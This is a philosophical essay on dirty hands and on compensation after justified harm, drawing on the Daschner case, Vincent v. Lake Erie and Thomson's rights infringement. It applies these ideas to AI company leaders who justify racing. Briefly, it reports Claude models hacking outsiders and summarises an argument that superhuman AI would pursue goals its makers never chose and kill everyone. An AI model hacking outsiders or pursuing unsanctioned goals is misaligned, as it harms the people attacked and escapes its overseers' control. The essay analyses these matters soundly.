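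One of his replies relies on Stuart Hampshire, who thought that the demands of public and private life are different but equally valid. Politicians may need a ruthlessness that would be a vice in private life. On this account, a politician can do right in her public role and still do wrong by her private morality.

That avoids the contradiction, but only by measuring the act against two standards, and the prisoner may not care which one the politician meets. Cullity argues that a special "political" justification will satisfy the politician and the people who benefit, but not the people she harms, and that it is therefore no justification at all. Eggert adds that duties can conflict within one sphere of life. The AI leader is an example, because her duty not to damage the hospital's records and her reasons for racing both arise from running a company.

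De Wijze also has to explain why only some outweighed duties leave a stain on the agent. In one of his cases, a parent promises to take a child to the park but has to look after someone who is very ill. The parent should regret breaking the promise, but de Wijze does not think it leaves a moral remainder. In another, a police chief threatens to torture a kidnapper to save a child's life. Assuming the threat is justified, de Wijze thinks it leaves a serious moral remainder.

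He based the second case on a real event. As Eggert describes it, Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy police chief of Frankfurt, was questioning Magnus Gäfgen in September 2002 about an eleven-year-old boy whom Gäfgen had kidnapped four days earlier. Hours of interrogation had failed. Daschner feared the boy's life was in imminent danger, so he ordered his subordinates to threaten Gäfgen with torture.

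De Wijze explains the contrast with a distinction from Lisa Tessman's *Moral Failure* (2015). A moral requirement is negotiable if the agent can make up for failing to meet it with a substitute or compensation. The parent can take the child to the park another day and buy an ice cream. A requirement is non-negotiable if nothing would make up for failing to meet it. Tessman associates such requirements with "sacred values", which people cannot even think of trading for something else. She holds that non-negotiable requirements remain requirements even when the agent can't meet them. Martha Nussbaum takes a similar view of the central capabilities that a dignified human life needs, such as good health and adequate nutrition.

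The distinction explains why offering an ice cream would insult a man whom the police had threatened with torture. But it depends on whether a loss can be compensated, which doesn't settle whether the victim was wronged. Nothing can replace the boy on the sled, yet the careful driver who killed him did not wrong him. A thief who steals £10 wrongs his victim, even though he could easily pay it back. To show that Daschner wronged Gäfgen, de Wijze needs to appeal to Gäfgen's right against torture as well as to the fact that no compensation would be adequate.

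The negotiable case is more damaging to the consistency objection than de Wijze suggests. He says the broken promise leaves no remainder because the parent can compensate the child. But compensation makes up for the loss only once the parent provides it. Until then, the child has the same claim as the promisee in Ross's example, which is a reason to reject step 2.

The two kinds of requirement therefore challenge different parts of the objection. Negotiable requirements suggest that an agent can owe something without having done wrong. Non-negotiable requirements suggest, if Tessman is right, that a justified act can still be a moral failure. The damaged hospital records involve a negotiable requirement, like the promise, if someone can restore them. A catastrophe that killed people would involve a non-negotiable one, like the torture, because no payment from the AI leader could make up for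 it.

### Tragic remorse

De Wijze's last reply is that people who get their hands dirty should feel what he calls tragic remorse, which combines guilt and shame but differs from the remorse of an ordinary wrongdoer. The agent feels violated, compromised and dirtied, and she recognises the harm she could not avoid doing, but she does not think she is morally defective or hate herself for what she did. De Wijze thinks this is the right response when other people's evil plans force someone to choose between evils.

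Nick (2019), in *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies*, defends tragic remorse and says it helps the agent understand what morality requires, makes her deliberate in the right way, and makes her behaviour intelligible to others. If the politician joked about the prisoner over dinner that evening, we would suspect she had never understood what she was ordering.

These are good reasons to want politicians who are capable of tragic remorse, but Nielsen could want such politicians too. His politician also has to understand that torture is a grave evil, or she could not judge that the bombs were worse. Tragic remorse might show that she understands this without showing that she did wrong.

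De Wijze's description of the emotion also makes it less useful as evidence of guilt. Ordinary remorse includes the thought "I did wrong and I am to blame". He reasonably removes the blame, because the politician did what she should have done. What remains is largely a feeling of contamination, and people can feel contaminated by things done to them. A hostage forced to read out a hateful statement may feel dirty for years without having wronged anyone. To connect tragic remorse with a wrong, de Wijze has to rely on its other part, the agent's recognition of what she did to her victim.

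Other defenders of dirty hands describe the emotion differently. Nick reports that Carla Bagnoli favours Williams's agent-regret and that Marcia Baron favours remorse and agent-regret, each tempering the other. Agent-regret does not imply wrongdoing, so if that is what the politician feels, her feeling is compatible with Nielsen's view.

### Can lived experience break the tie?

De Wijze thinks that the theoretical arguments about moral dilemmas and all-things-considered judgements have reached a stalemate and that experience should break it, though he does not claim that tragic remorse alone refutes Nielsen. He suggests that most moral theorists have missed something by paying little attention to the many people in novels, films, histories and political writing who do wrong for good reasons.

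He illustrates the gap with a remark by Walzer about a different dispute. Walzer holds that soldiers on both sides of a war are moral equals. Jeff McMahan thinks soldiers who fight for the unjust side act unjustly, much as criminals do when they fight the police. Walzer believed McMahan had won the argument among philosophers, while he had won it among army, navy and air force officers. De Wijze thinks the officers' view deserves weight because they do the fighting. The officers also have an interest in the answer, since McMahan's view would make many soldiers wrongdoers.

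Experience can break a tie between two theories only if one leads us to expect it more than the other does. Nielsen, like Hare, predicts that decent politicians will feel distress when they order something terrible. Suppose his theory and de Wijze's both predict distress in 90 out of 100 such politicians. If we then find that 90 are distressed, we have learned nothing about which theory is true.

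De Wijze needs evidence of something more specific than distress. It would help him if people who had done terrible things for good reasons regularly sought out their victims, and if the victims regularly accepted the justification and still expected an apology. Novels can depict such behaviour and persuade us that it makes sense. But a novelist chooses the characters and their reactions, so a tragic novel is weaker evidence than a real case.

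De Wijze also accepts that social manipulation could produce a corrupted form of tragic remorse. We would need to distinguish it from the sound form by something other than the strength of the feeling. An AI leader who speaks movingly about the burden of her decision may understand what she has done to others, or she may have learned that audiences admire displays of anguish. We would learn more from whether she restores the hospital's records than from how she speaks.

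Experience therefore gives de Wijze some support, mainly against theorists who would dismiss every feeling that does not fit their principles, but it does not establish that a justified act can be wrong.

### Is the dispute only about a word?

De Wijze writes that a dirty-handed act "remains a disvalue even though it is justified", and that people should note and regret this. Nielsen could agree with all of this, since he calls torture an evil and thinks that only a greater evil could justify it. If "still wrong" means only that there was a weighty reason against the act, he already believes that such an act is still wrong, and the two philosophers disagree only about wording.

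One way to find out is to set their views on Walzer's politician side by side, assuming that torture really was the lesser evil.

| Question | Nielsen | De Wijze |
|---|---|---|
| Should she give the order? | Yes | Yes |
| Was there a weighty reason against it? | Yes | Yes |
| Was it wrong on balance? | No | No |
| Would we expect her to be distressed? | Yes | Yes |
| Did she do wrong? | No | Yes |
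| Can the prisoner complain that she wronged him? | No, by implication | Yes |

They agree about the first four questions. Unless the prisoner's complaint makes a difference to what the politician should do, their disagreement about the fifth is only verbal, and they could settle it by agreeing on one sense of "wrong".

Punishment can't make the difference Walzer hoped for if Neil Levy, another contributor to Primoratz's volume, is right. Like Coady, Levy thinks that a politician who did what she should have done does not deserve punishment. He adds that punishing her could not sensibly aim to deter similar acts, because she ought to do the same again in the same circumstances. But she could still compensate the prisoner, and a person can apologise for something she would do again.

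A defender of dirty hands therefore needs a case in which regret alone does not explain what the agent owes. Suppose the AI leader's decision to race costs the hospital's patients £1 million, because someone has to reconstruct their records, and costs a rival company's shareholders £1 million, because her product is better. The leader may regret both losses equally. But most people would say that she should go to the patients, explain what happened and offer to pay, and that she doesn't need to do any of this for the shareholders.

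The losses are the same size, so regret about them cannot explain the difference. A natural explanation is that the patients had a right that she not damage their records, whereas the shareholders had no right to be free from competition. That right must still count for something when the reasons for racing outweigh it, or the patients would be in the same position as the shareholders.

Cullity's view, as Primoratz reports it, gives a reason to deny that the leader wronged the patients. On this view, a person who has to break a moral rule through no fault of her own can justify her act to the people it harms. She should regret the act but need not feel remorse, because she has not wronged them. If her own misconduct created the situation, she has wronged them. The leader could tell the patients that racing reduced the risk of a catastrophe for everyone, including them, and that she could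 not have raced without the hurried test.

The patients might accept all of this and still ask who will pay for the records. The leader has justified damaging the records, but she has not justified making the patients pay for the damage. Cullity could agree that she should pay and still maintain that she never wronged the patients. Eggert, who thinks that duties of repair can follow from permissible acts, would say that she owes them the same amount because she wronged them.

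The two views differ more sharply over how the leader should apologize. She can say she is sorry about what happened to the patients, as anyone might, if Cullity is right. But if Eggert is right, she should apologize for what she did to them and admit that they were entitled to better treatment, even though she would make the same decision again. A critic will find this admission confused. The patients may think that without it, she has paid for their records but has not acknowledged that the records belonged to them.

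## Compensation after justified harm, from a 1910 court case to 2025

According to step 2 of the consistency objection, someone who has done nothing wrong owes nothing for what she did. In 1910 a Minnesota court made a company pay for damage that its crew had been right to cause, and philosophers have since used similar examples to argue about where such debts come from.

### The ship and the dock

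On 27 November 1905, the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm began. By about ten in the evening, when the crew finished unloading, the wind had reached 50 miles per hour and was still rising. They signalled for a tug, but none could come. The ship would probably have drifted away if untied, so the crew kept it tied to the dock and replaced each rope that broke or wore thin. The waves kept lifting the ship and throwing it against the dock.

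The dock's owners sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court of Minnesota as *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910). They had alleged negligence and asked for $1,200, according to the court's report, but the jury put the damage at $500.

The majority of the judges found that the crew had not been negligent and had shown good judgement in staying, since leaving would have been highly imprudent. The shipowner argued that it could not be liable for doing what prudence required, but the majority still made it pay the $500.

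They explained that the shipowner would have owed nothing for an accident, such as the storm disabling the ship and throwing her against the dock. But the crew had deliberately held her where she would do damage, and so had "preserved the ship at the expense of the dock". The judges compared this to taking a valuable cable from the dock. Even if the crew were justified in taking it, the owner could recover its value. They also noted that theologians thought a starving man could take food without moral guilt, but the judges thought he should pay for it once he was able to.

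Two judges dissented. Justice Lewis called the damage an inevitable accident and argued that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships to use it accepts the risk of storms.

The case shows that the law does not always follow step 2, but it is weaker evidence about morality, because courts can have practical reasons for making people pay. It is also less clear that the dock's owners had any complaint if, as Lewis argued, they had accepted the chance of storm damage as part of their business.

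### The hiker and the steak

*Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (Feinberg, 1977) gives an example that involves no contract. A backpacker in the mountains is caught in an unexpected blizzard and will die without shelter. She finds a locked cabin, boarded up for the winter, and smashes a window to get in. For three days she eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm.

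Feinberg thinks that she is justified in doing all this, and that almost everyone would agree she owes the owner compensation. She owes it for the same reason people have to repay debts and return what they borrow. If the owner had no right against what she did, she might send him money out of sympathy or charity, but it would not be compensation. Feinberg concludes that he kept his right throughout the storm and that people can be justified in failing to do their duty.

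He takes the terms for this from Thomson (1977), in *Self-Defense and Rights*. To infringe a right is to do something that the other person has a right that you not do. To violate it is to infringe it and also act wrongly or unjustly in doing so. Thomson's own example is a child who will die without protein. The only protein available is a steak in a locked freezer on someone's porch, and the freezer's owner is away for the weekend. Her argument about the person who breaks in and takes the steak for the child goes as follows:

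1. He acts permissibly.
2. He must pay for the steak and the damaged freezer.
3. He would owe nothing if he had done nothing that the owner had a right that he not do.
4. So the owner had a right that he not break in and take the steak.
5. Since he acted permissibly, he infringed this right without violating it.

Thomson says the debt shows "conclusively" that the owner had such a right. If she is correct, step 2 is false, because the man has not acted wrongly but still owes something. Ross had said much the same about someone who rightly breaks a promise, but in this case nobody has promised anything.

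In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) extends the argument to promises. Suppose she promises one banana to C and another to D, then finds that she has only one. Williams and Marcus thought it could be true both that she ought to give C a banana and that she ought to give D one. Thomson finds this odd, since being told both doesn't help someone decide what to do with her only banana. But her promises gave C and D each a claim, and giving someone a claim partly means that you may have to make amends if you don't meet it. So if she rightly gives the banana to C, she can owe D amends even though it is false that she ought to have given it to him.

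She also distinguishes acting wrongly from wronging someone. "I would be acting wrongly if I did not give C a banana" means that she ought to give him one, but "I would wrong C if I did not give him a banana" does not. So a defender of the consistency objection who points out that the hiker did not act wrongly still has to show that she did not wrong the cabin's owner.

The difficulty for Thomson is that duties to compensate do not seem to correspond to rights. In the 1976 lecture that became *Self-Defense and Rights*, she says that a driver who turns a trolley onto one person to save five need not compensate that person's heirs. But she thinks someone who kills an innocent person in self-defence does owe compensation, "for I take your life to save mine". Feinberg agrees about a similar case, in which a man can stop an attacking tank only by firing at it, although the attacker has tied a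 child to the front. Feinberg says the man would have a strong obligation to "set things straight somehow" with the child's parents.

The person on the track is as innocent as the child on the tank. If infringing a right were enough to make someone owe compensation, the trolley driver should owe it too, unless the person on the track had no right against him. Thomson leaves that question open. Her explanation of the self-defence case suggests that it matters who benefits, but she thinks the man who took the steak has to pay even though he did not eat it.

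### Rights with exceptions

Step 3 of Thomson's argument is easier to doubt if we think rights have exceptions. Eggert discusses two philosophers who defend this view, known as specificationism. Hillel Steiner holds that rights never conflict once we define them precisely enough. John Oberdiek holds that justifiable conduct "is not opposed to any right in any way". Shafer-Landau applies the idea to the cabin, arguing that if the hiker could permissibly enter without asking, the owner's right must have contained an exception for certain emergencies.

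*Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* (Spafford, 2025) explains two ways the exception can work. Perhaps the owner always has the same right, which only ever applied against people whose survival does not depend on his cabin. Or perhaps his right is conditional and lapses when the hiker's life comes to depend on getting in. In either case, she infringes none of his rights.

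Feinberg objects that a complete statement of a right would be as long as a book, that nobody has written one, and that people who agree that everyone has a right to life would split into "a hundred quarreling sects" over the details. The objection is weak because most people can use a word correctly without being able to define it, and they may know they have a right without being able to list its exceptions.

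Thomson has a better objection. A specificationist might explain why it is permissible to kill an attacker by saying that the attacker has only a right not to be killed wrongly. That explains nothing, since it amounts to saying that the killing is permissible because it isn't wrong. Listing particular exceptions does not help much if we can tell what belongs on the list only by first working out which killings are permissible.

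Specificationists also have to explain why the hiker pays. *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3* (2013), a blog post, discusses Gaus's answer that the emergency replaces the owner's right that the hiker stay out with a right that she not use his cabin without compensating him. The post objects that, on this view, she would not infringe his right as long as she paid, but she owes him amends because she wronged him.

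That objection assumes what Gaus denies. A driver who uses a toll road owes the toll, and nobody thinks she has wronged the road's owner by driving on it. The hiker might owe the cabin's owner in the same way. A hiker with no money is a harder case for Gaus. If the owner has a right that nobody use his cabin without paying, she seems to violate it when she uses the cabin to save her life. Gaus could add that she has to pay only if she becomes able to, as the Minnesota judges said of the starving man. But the owner, left with a broken window, may then reasonably wonder why his right should depend on how much money she has.

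### Debts that do not come from rights

Other explanations of the debt do not depend on the owner's rights. One is that the hiker should pay because she gained at his expense. Loren Lomasky wrote about the cabin in a volume on compensatory justice. According to Chapman's *Introduction* to the volume, Lomasky sees people as pursuing their own projects and thinks the hiker upset a moral balance with the owner that only compensation can restore. Lomasky believes that she infringed a right, but Spafford constructs a version of Lomasky's argument that does not rely on rights, in which it is unfair for one person to bear the losses from an act when another gets the benefits.

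This fits the dock, which the shipowner used to save its own more valuable property. It fits the freezer less well, because the child benefited. Spafford likewise objects that the person who infringes a right is often not the one who gains from it. The size of the award is another problem, because the judges made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock regardless of what the ship was worth. If the ship had sunk the next morning anyway, the shipowner would have gained nothing from using the dock, but the dock's owners would still have been $500 worse off and would surely have expected the money.

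Spafford would prefer the cost to be shared. He argues against what he calls the compensation thesis, which says that anyone who infringes a right and causes a loss must personally compensate the victim, at least in part. In one of his cases, an unforeseeable computer glitch sends someone an email that seems to give permission for something. We might imagine a builder who gets such an email from a homeowner's account, asking him to knock down her garden wall, and does so. He has wronged her, since she never agreed, but he is not to blame.

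Spafford thinks that three claims about such cases cannot all be true:

- The builder wronged the homeowner.
- Someone who infringes a right must personally pay for the loss.
- An acceptable theory of rights cannot distribute costs unfairly.

Spafford rejects the second claim because it would be unfair to make a careful and blameless builder pay the whole bill. He defends a form of luck egalitarianism, the view that nobody should be worse off than others merely through bad luck. On his version, the builder and the homeowner should each bear half the cost. The builder must still apologise to the homeowner because he infringed her right, unlike someone who imposes a cost without infringing anybody's right.

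When an act produces both a gain and a loss, Spafford would have the people affected share both. Suppose two people are equally well off, and an act produces a gain of 100 units for one and a loss of 20 for the other. The first 20 units of the gain cover the loss, and the two split the remaining 80 equally, so each ends up 40 units better off. Spafford argues that the person who suffered the loss needs no further compensation for the infringement, since he has already recovered what he lost.

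The builder differs from the hiker in that he acted on a mistake. Spafford thinks his act was impermissible all things considered, although nobody should blame him. The hiker knew that the cabin belonged to someone else and used it because she needed it. It seems less unfair to make her pay the full cost, because she chose knowingly. It is also not obvious how she could share the benefit with the owner, since the benefit was her life.

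Spafford denies that every infringed right creates a debt. That does not refute Thomson's argument, which relies on the reverse claim, that every debt of this kind comes from an infringed right. But Spafford also thinks the cost should be shared when someone blamelessly causes a loss without infringing any right. If he is correct about that, some debts of this kind have another source, and we cannot infer from the hiker's debt alone that the owner had a right.

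How much she owes may depend on what she could have foreseen. Suppose one of the chairs she burns looks ordinary but is a rare antique worth more than the cabin. *Responsibility and Compensation Rights* discusses whether a person who infringes a right owes full compensation for the harm or only for the part she is responsible for. On the second view, the hiker might owe only the price of an ordinary chair. The owner would then bear most of the loss, although he did nothing to cause it.

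None of this requires the hiker to be at fault. Lane objected to the idea of unavoidable wrongdoing partly because it makes a person's moral record depend on luck. Compensation is easier to reconcile with luck, because a debt costs the hiker money without making her a worse person. Heinzelmann argues in *Compensation and moral luck* that people may owe compensation for harm outside their control, and that this is not troubling.

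Another defense of the debt appeals to its effects. If shipowners have to pay for damage to docks, a captain will stay tied up only when the ship is worth more than the damage. Otherwise, he may wreck an expensive dock to save a cheap boat. Payment also makes it easier for dock owners to tolerate ships in trouble. The Minnesota judges mentioned a Vermont case in which a man's representative untied a ship sheltering at his private dock, and the man had to pay for the damage to the ship. They thought that if the ship had stayed and damaged the dock, her owner would have owed compensation.

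But making dock owners bear the risk, as Lewis wanted, might work just as well, since they could charge higher fees or build stronger docks. Which rule has better effects depends on facts about shipping, and the hiker does not seem to need such facts to know that she should pay for the window. Also, if a rule is justified only by its effects, the dock's owner has no complaint of his own if the rule stops being useful.

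### What an apology adds

Under each of these explanations, the hiker should pay something. A defender of step 2 can therefore accept the debt but say she owes it for a benefit, or as her share of a cost, rather than for what she did. The explanations differ more on whether she also owes the owner an apology.

| Why the hiker pays | Does the explanation need a right against this use? | Does she owe an apology as well? |
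|---|---|---|
| She infringed the owner's right (Feinberg, Thomson) | Yes | An apology fits, since she did something he had a right that she not do |
| His right allowed emergency use at a price (Gaus) | No | Only if she fails to pay |
| They should share the cost fairly (Spafford) | No | Yes, if she also infringed his right |
| She gained at his expense | No | No, though she might thank him |
| Making people pay has good effects | No | Only if apologising has good effects too |

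Feinberg says it would be appropriate for the hiker to express her gratitude and her regrets about the damage. Neither shows that the owner's right survived the storm, since people also thank a host for dinner and can regret breaking a window they had every right to break. Someone who thinks she should not only pay but also apologize and admit that the cabin was not hers to use has a reason to believe that the right survived, though a specificationist will say that she has nothing to admit.

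### Eggert on repair

Thomson and Feinberg infer the right the owner had during the storm from what the hiker owes afterwards. Eggert, whose article appeared online in 2023 and in its journal's 2025 volume, says only that intuitions about compensation may be a reliable guide to the duties people had beforehand. Her own argument for pro tanto wrongs is that an overridden duty keeps its force because nothing has removed it.

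This caution protects Eggert from Spafford, because her case does not rest on the hiker's debt and so loses nothing if the debt comes from fairness and not from the owner's right. But it also leaves her with less to say to a specificationist, who thinks the duty never covered emergencies and so nothing had to remove it. Her main reply, that specificationism turns rights into conclusions about what is permissible, is close to Thomson's charge of circularity. It gives us a reason to want rights that count before we reach a verdict, but it does not show that any particular right, such as the cabin owner's, extends to the case at hand. The debt would be some evidence that it does.

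Eggert also replies to what she calls political consequentialism, the view that people must give more weight to outcomes in politics than in private life. On this view, a leader who overrides someone's rights for a good enough result has only done her job, and her hands are clean. Eggert answers that politics is not special, since many professions require people to put certain outcomes first. She suspects that politicians' duties to their own communities explain their position better than any general principle about consequences. Her more important objection is that such a theory can guide a leader's choice but cannot account for the harm that choice does, such as the death of the one person on the trolley track.

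A consequentialist will answer that she does recognise the harm, because she weighs the one death against the five. She can also support a rule that makes people pay for the damage they cause, as the dock case shows. But she cannot easily say that the harm gives the victim a claim that remains after she has weighed it. Eggert's objection is therefore stronger when the victim wants an apology than when he wants money.

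Eggert says that the agent may owe apologies or compensation but gives no rule for deciding which, or how much. She is clearer that people who have to commit wrongs to prevent something worse should try to change the institutions that put them in that position. Her example is Carne Ross, a British diplomat who resigned over the Iraq War because, as she tells it, his job required moral sacrifices so often that dirty hands had become normal.

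### The threat to Gäfgen

The article opens with the case of Daschner, the police official who ordered a threat of torture to save the boy Gäfgen had kidnapped. Many people think the police may never threaten torture. If they are right, Daschner did wrong in the ordinary way and the consistency objection cannot be used to defend him. Suppose instead that the threat was justified.

The explanations that worked for the dock do not help much here. Gäfgen may have been terrified, but there was no damaged property to pay for. If the threat had saved the boy, the boy would have gained from it, and Daschner would have had no profit to return. It would also be strange to ask Daschner and Gäfgen to share the burden of Gäfgen's fear.

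So if Daschner owed Gäfgen anything, it was probably for infringing his right not to be threatened. But unlike the cabin's owner, Gäfgen had created the emergency and could have ended it by talking, so he may have forfeited that right. Eggert counts a case as one of dirty hands only if the victim has neither waived nor forfeited the right infringed. On that view, if Gäfgen had forfeited his right, Daschner did not have dirty hands, at least with respect to Gäfgen.

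Thomson gives a reason to be careful about forfeiture. She imagines a man who attacks someone with a tank. The tank stalls, and he climbs out and breaks both ankles. His intended victim may no longer kill him, and a surgeon certainly may not cut him up to save five patients who need organs. If the attack had cost him his right to life, it is hard to see why killing him would be wrong in these cases. Gäfgen, in custody, was as unable to attack anyone as the man with broken ankles. But Daschner believed that Gäfgen's silence was still endangering the boy, so in that respect Gäfgen was more like the man in the moving tank. Thomson's example doesn't settle which comparison is better.

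If Gäfgen kept his right, then on Eggert's view Daschner may owe him an apology. Many people would find it grotesque for a policeman to apologise to a kidnapper, and the boy's family might find it unbearable. But Daschner could make a narrow apology, admitting that no prisoner, including Gäfgen, should be treated that way, while still saying that he had put the boy's life first and would do so again.

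Punishment would be another way to acknowledge the wrong. Levy thought it could not be justified when the agent had done what he should. De Wijze (2018), in *Punishing “Dirty Hands”*, replies with three grounds for it. Punishment could let the agent do penance and be free of the stain, show that others recognise the evil the victim suffered, or hold the agent responsible for his part in causing something terrible. But de Wijze also finds a problem in Walzer. If punishing someone for a justified wrong dirties the punishers' own hands, somebody should punish them too, and so on without end. Repair does not lead to this regress, because Daschner would not wrong anyone by apologising to Gäfgen, nor does the hiker by paying for the window.

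## 2015 to 2026: AI leaders who call racing the least-bad option

Daschner ordered the threat because he believed he could still save the boy, but Gäfgen had already killed him. AI leaders who defend racing rely on the belief that someone more dangerous would lead if they held back, and several have put it in writing. Like Daschner, they cannot check their belief when they act.

### What the leaders have said

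In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the exchange, which led to the founding of OpenAI. In February 2016, Musk wrote that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, won.

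Altman's email contains both parts of the justification. He predicts that AI will be built whatever he does, and he prefers that someone other than Google build it. He gives no reason in the email for thinking Google would do it worse.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company said it expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and was not confident that this would go well. It also accepted a limit on its own racing by pledging, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

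Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The least-bad argument has become company policy, because the decision to stop once depended on Anthropic's own safeguards and now also depends on how close its rivals are.

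Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" (*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express).

Neither Amodei nor Altman proposed to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". At the end of that month, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

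Amodei would object to the word "racing". He calls his strategy a "race to the top", by which he means showing that responsible practices are possible, so that recruits and customers push other companies to adopt them. He says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but adds that the strategy works better for the company in the lead. According to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he also told CNN that if "we" go too slowly, the wrong people will be in charge of the technology.

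So he has two reasons to stay at the frontier. Staying there keeps more dangerous builders from leading, and it makes other builders safer. In the invented example, the leader's racing cuts the risk from her rivals' systems from 10% to 3%, and either effect could explain the drop.

### Risks, costs and mistakes

All these leaders admit that AI is risky, but when they mention costs, they often mean costs to their own companies. In October 2026, Amodei answered criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that had made AI safer but cost Anthropic commercially. Those costs came from Anthropic's own caution. In November he came closer to naming a harm to other people when he wrote that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which he called a tension.

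Amodei also admits mistakes, but not about building AI itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises his reply to Calvin. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled three matters better, including a letter to Congress about incidents in which its Claude models hacked outsiders, and a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws. The items on Calvin's list that look most like racing included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei regarded those as ordinary business. He defended the change to the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility.

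In a September interview with CBS, Dario Amodei said that the AI industry had "lied" about the risks for too long, according to the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026) reports that he said Anthropic had never done so. He also said he was not comfortable with a private company building this technology. Lying is a wrong, but he attributes it to other companies, and a person can be uncomfortable doing something without thinking that she has wronged anyone.

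That same month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and that Coxon was criticising the whole industry for moving too fast. The consistency objection protects a leader only if she has a justification, such as the claim that Anthropic lowers the overall risk. An appeal to the state of the industry can easily become an excuse instead.

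To admit a wrong in the relevant sense, a leader would have to say that the public has a complaint about the risk even if racing was the right choice. None of the statements above goes that far. Amodei seems to lean the other way on legal liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. The shipowner in the Duluth case had to pay even though the crew took reasonable care. But Amodei may think that a company can owe more than the law demands.

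### Being sincere and being right

Step 1 of the objection protects a leader only if racing really is justified. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl run AI companies in three separate worlds. Each believes that racing will lower the total chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8%.

- **Ana** has good evidence, and she is right.
- **Ben** has equally good evidence, but his rivals were secretly about to give up. If he had stayed out, the risk would have been 2%.
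- **Carl** is wrong in the same way as Ben, but his rivals had told him that they wanted to stop and he never followed it up.

The objection applies to Ana but not to Carl, who could easily have learned the truth and has neither a justification nor much of an excuse.

Ben is in Daschner's position, at least if Daschner had good reason to think that the boy was alive. If justification depends on the facts, as some philosophers think, Ben did the wrong thing but has an excuse. Step 2 then doesn't release him from owing anything, because it covers only people who have done no wrong. If justification depends on the evidence a person has, as others think, Ben was justified and the objection covers him, even though he exposed everyone to six extra points of risk.

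Gardner added that a person is justified only if she acts for the reasons that support the act. If so, a leader who races for the money is not justified even if racing is the least-bad option. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. This gives Amodei a strong interest in believing that Anthropic should stay in front, though it does not show that he is insincere. It also gives other people a reason to ask for better evidence than his confidence.

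The evidence also has to help a leader decide whether her own company should race. Amodei told CNN that he would rather not describe the danger as a 10% chance, as if someone were rolling dice. He said the chance of disaster is very low if the industry and the world take the right path, but could be higher than 10% if they take the wrong one. That is a sensible way to think about what everyone should do together, but the leader needs to compare the risk if her company races with the risk if it doesn't, given what everyone else is likely to do.

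### The case for racing

The main argument for racing is that other AI developers will not stop. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. If neither government will slow its own companies, the others will keep racing after one careful company drops out.

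A careful company can also use its lead to do some good. Amodei says that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against their use for hacking. In the meantime, it gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, and he says that many companies secured their systems before such models became widely available. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic said GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. If these accounts are accurate, such models would have arrived soon anyway, and Anthropic's lead gave defenders time to prepare.

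This is better evidence than a general claim to be responsible, because it describes something a less careful leader might not have done. But it comes from Anthropic, and nobody knows what another company would have done with the same lead.

There is also some evidence that Anthropic influences other companies. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. In September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. But thezvi reports that the companies have since given them less than full access.

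### The case against racing

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI much more capable than people would kill everyone, whether its builders were careful or careless. They say developers train AI systems without understanding or controlling the goals the systems end up with, so it would pursue goals its makers never chose. They want an international ban on building such an AI.

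Amodei believes that the risk depends on how people build AI and that the right choices can make it very small. As thezvi complains, Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Nobody has yet built the kind of system Yudkowsky and Soares describe, so neither view has been tested.

Their book can affect a leader's decision even if it does not convince her. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that they are right and catastrophe is certain if anyone builds such a system. If they are wrong, the risk is 8% if she races and 10% if she abstains, as before. Averaging the two possibilities gives 54% if she races and 55% if she abstains, so racing is still slightly better. But if a worldwide ban would remove the danger completely, and her abstaining would make a ban two percentage points more likely, abstaining would be better. These numbers are invented, but they show that a small effect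 on the chance of an agreement can matter more than the difference between a careful builder and a careless one.

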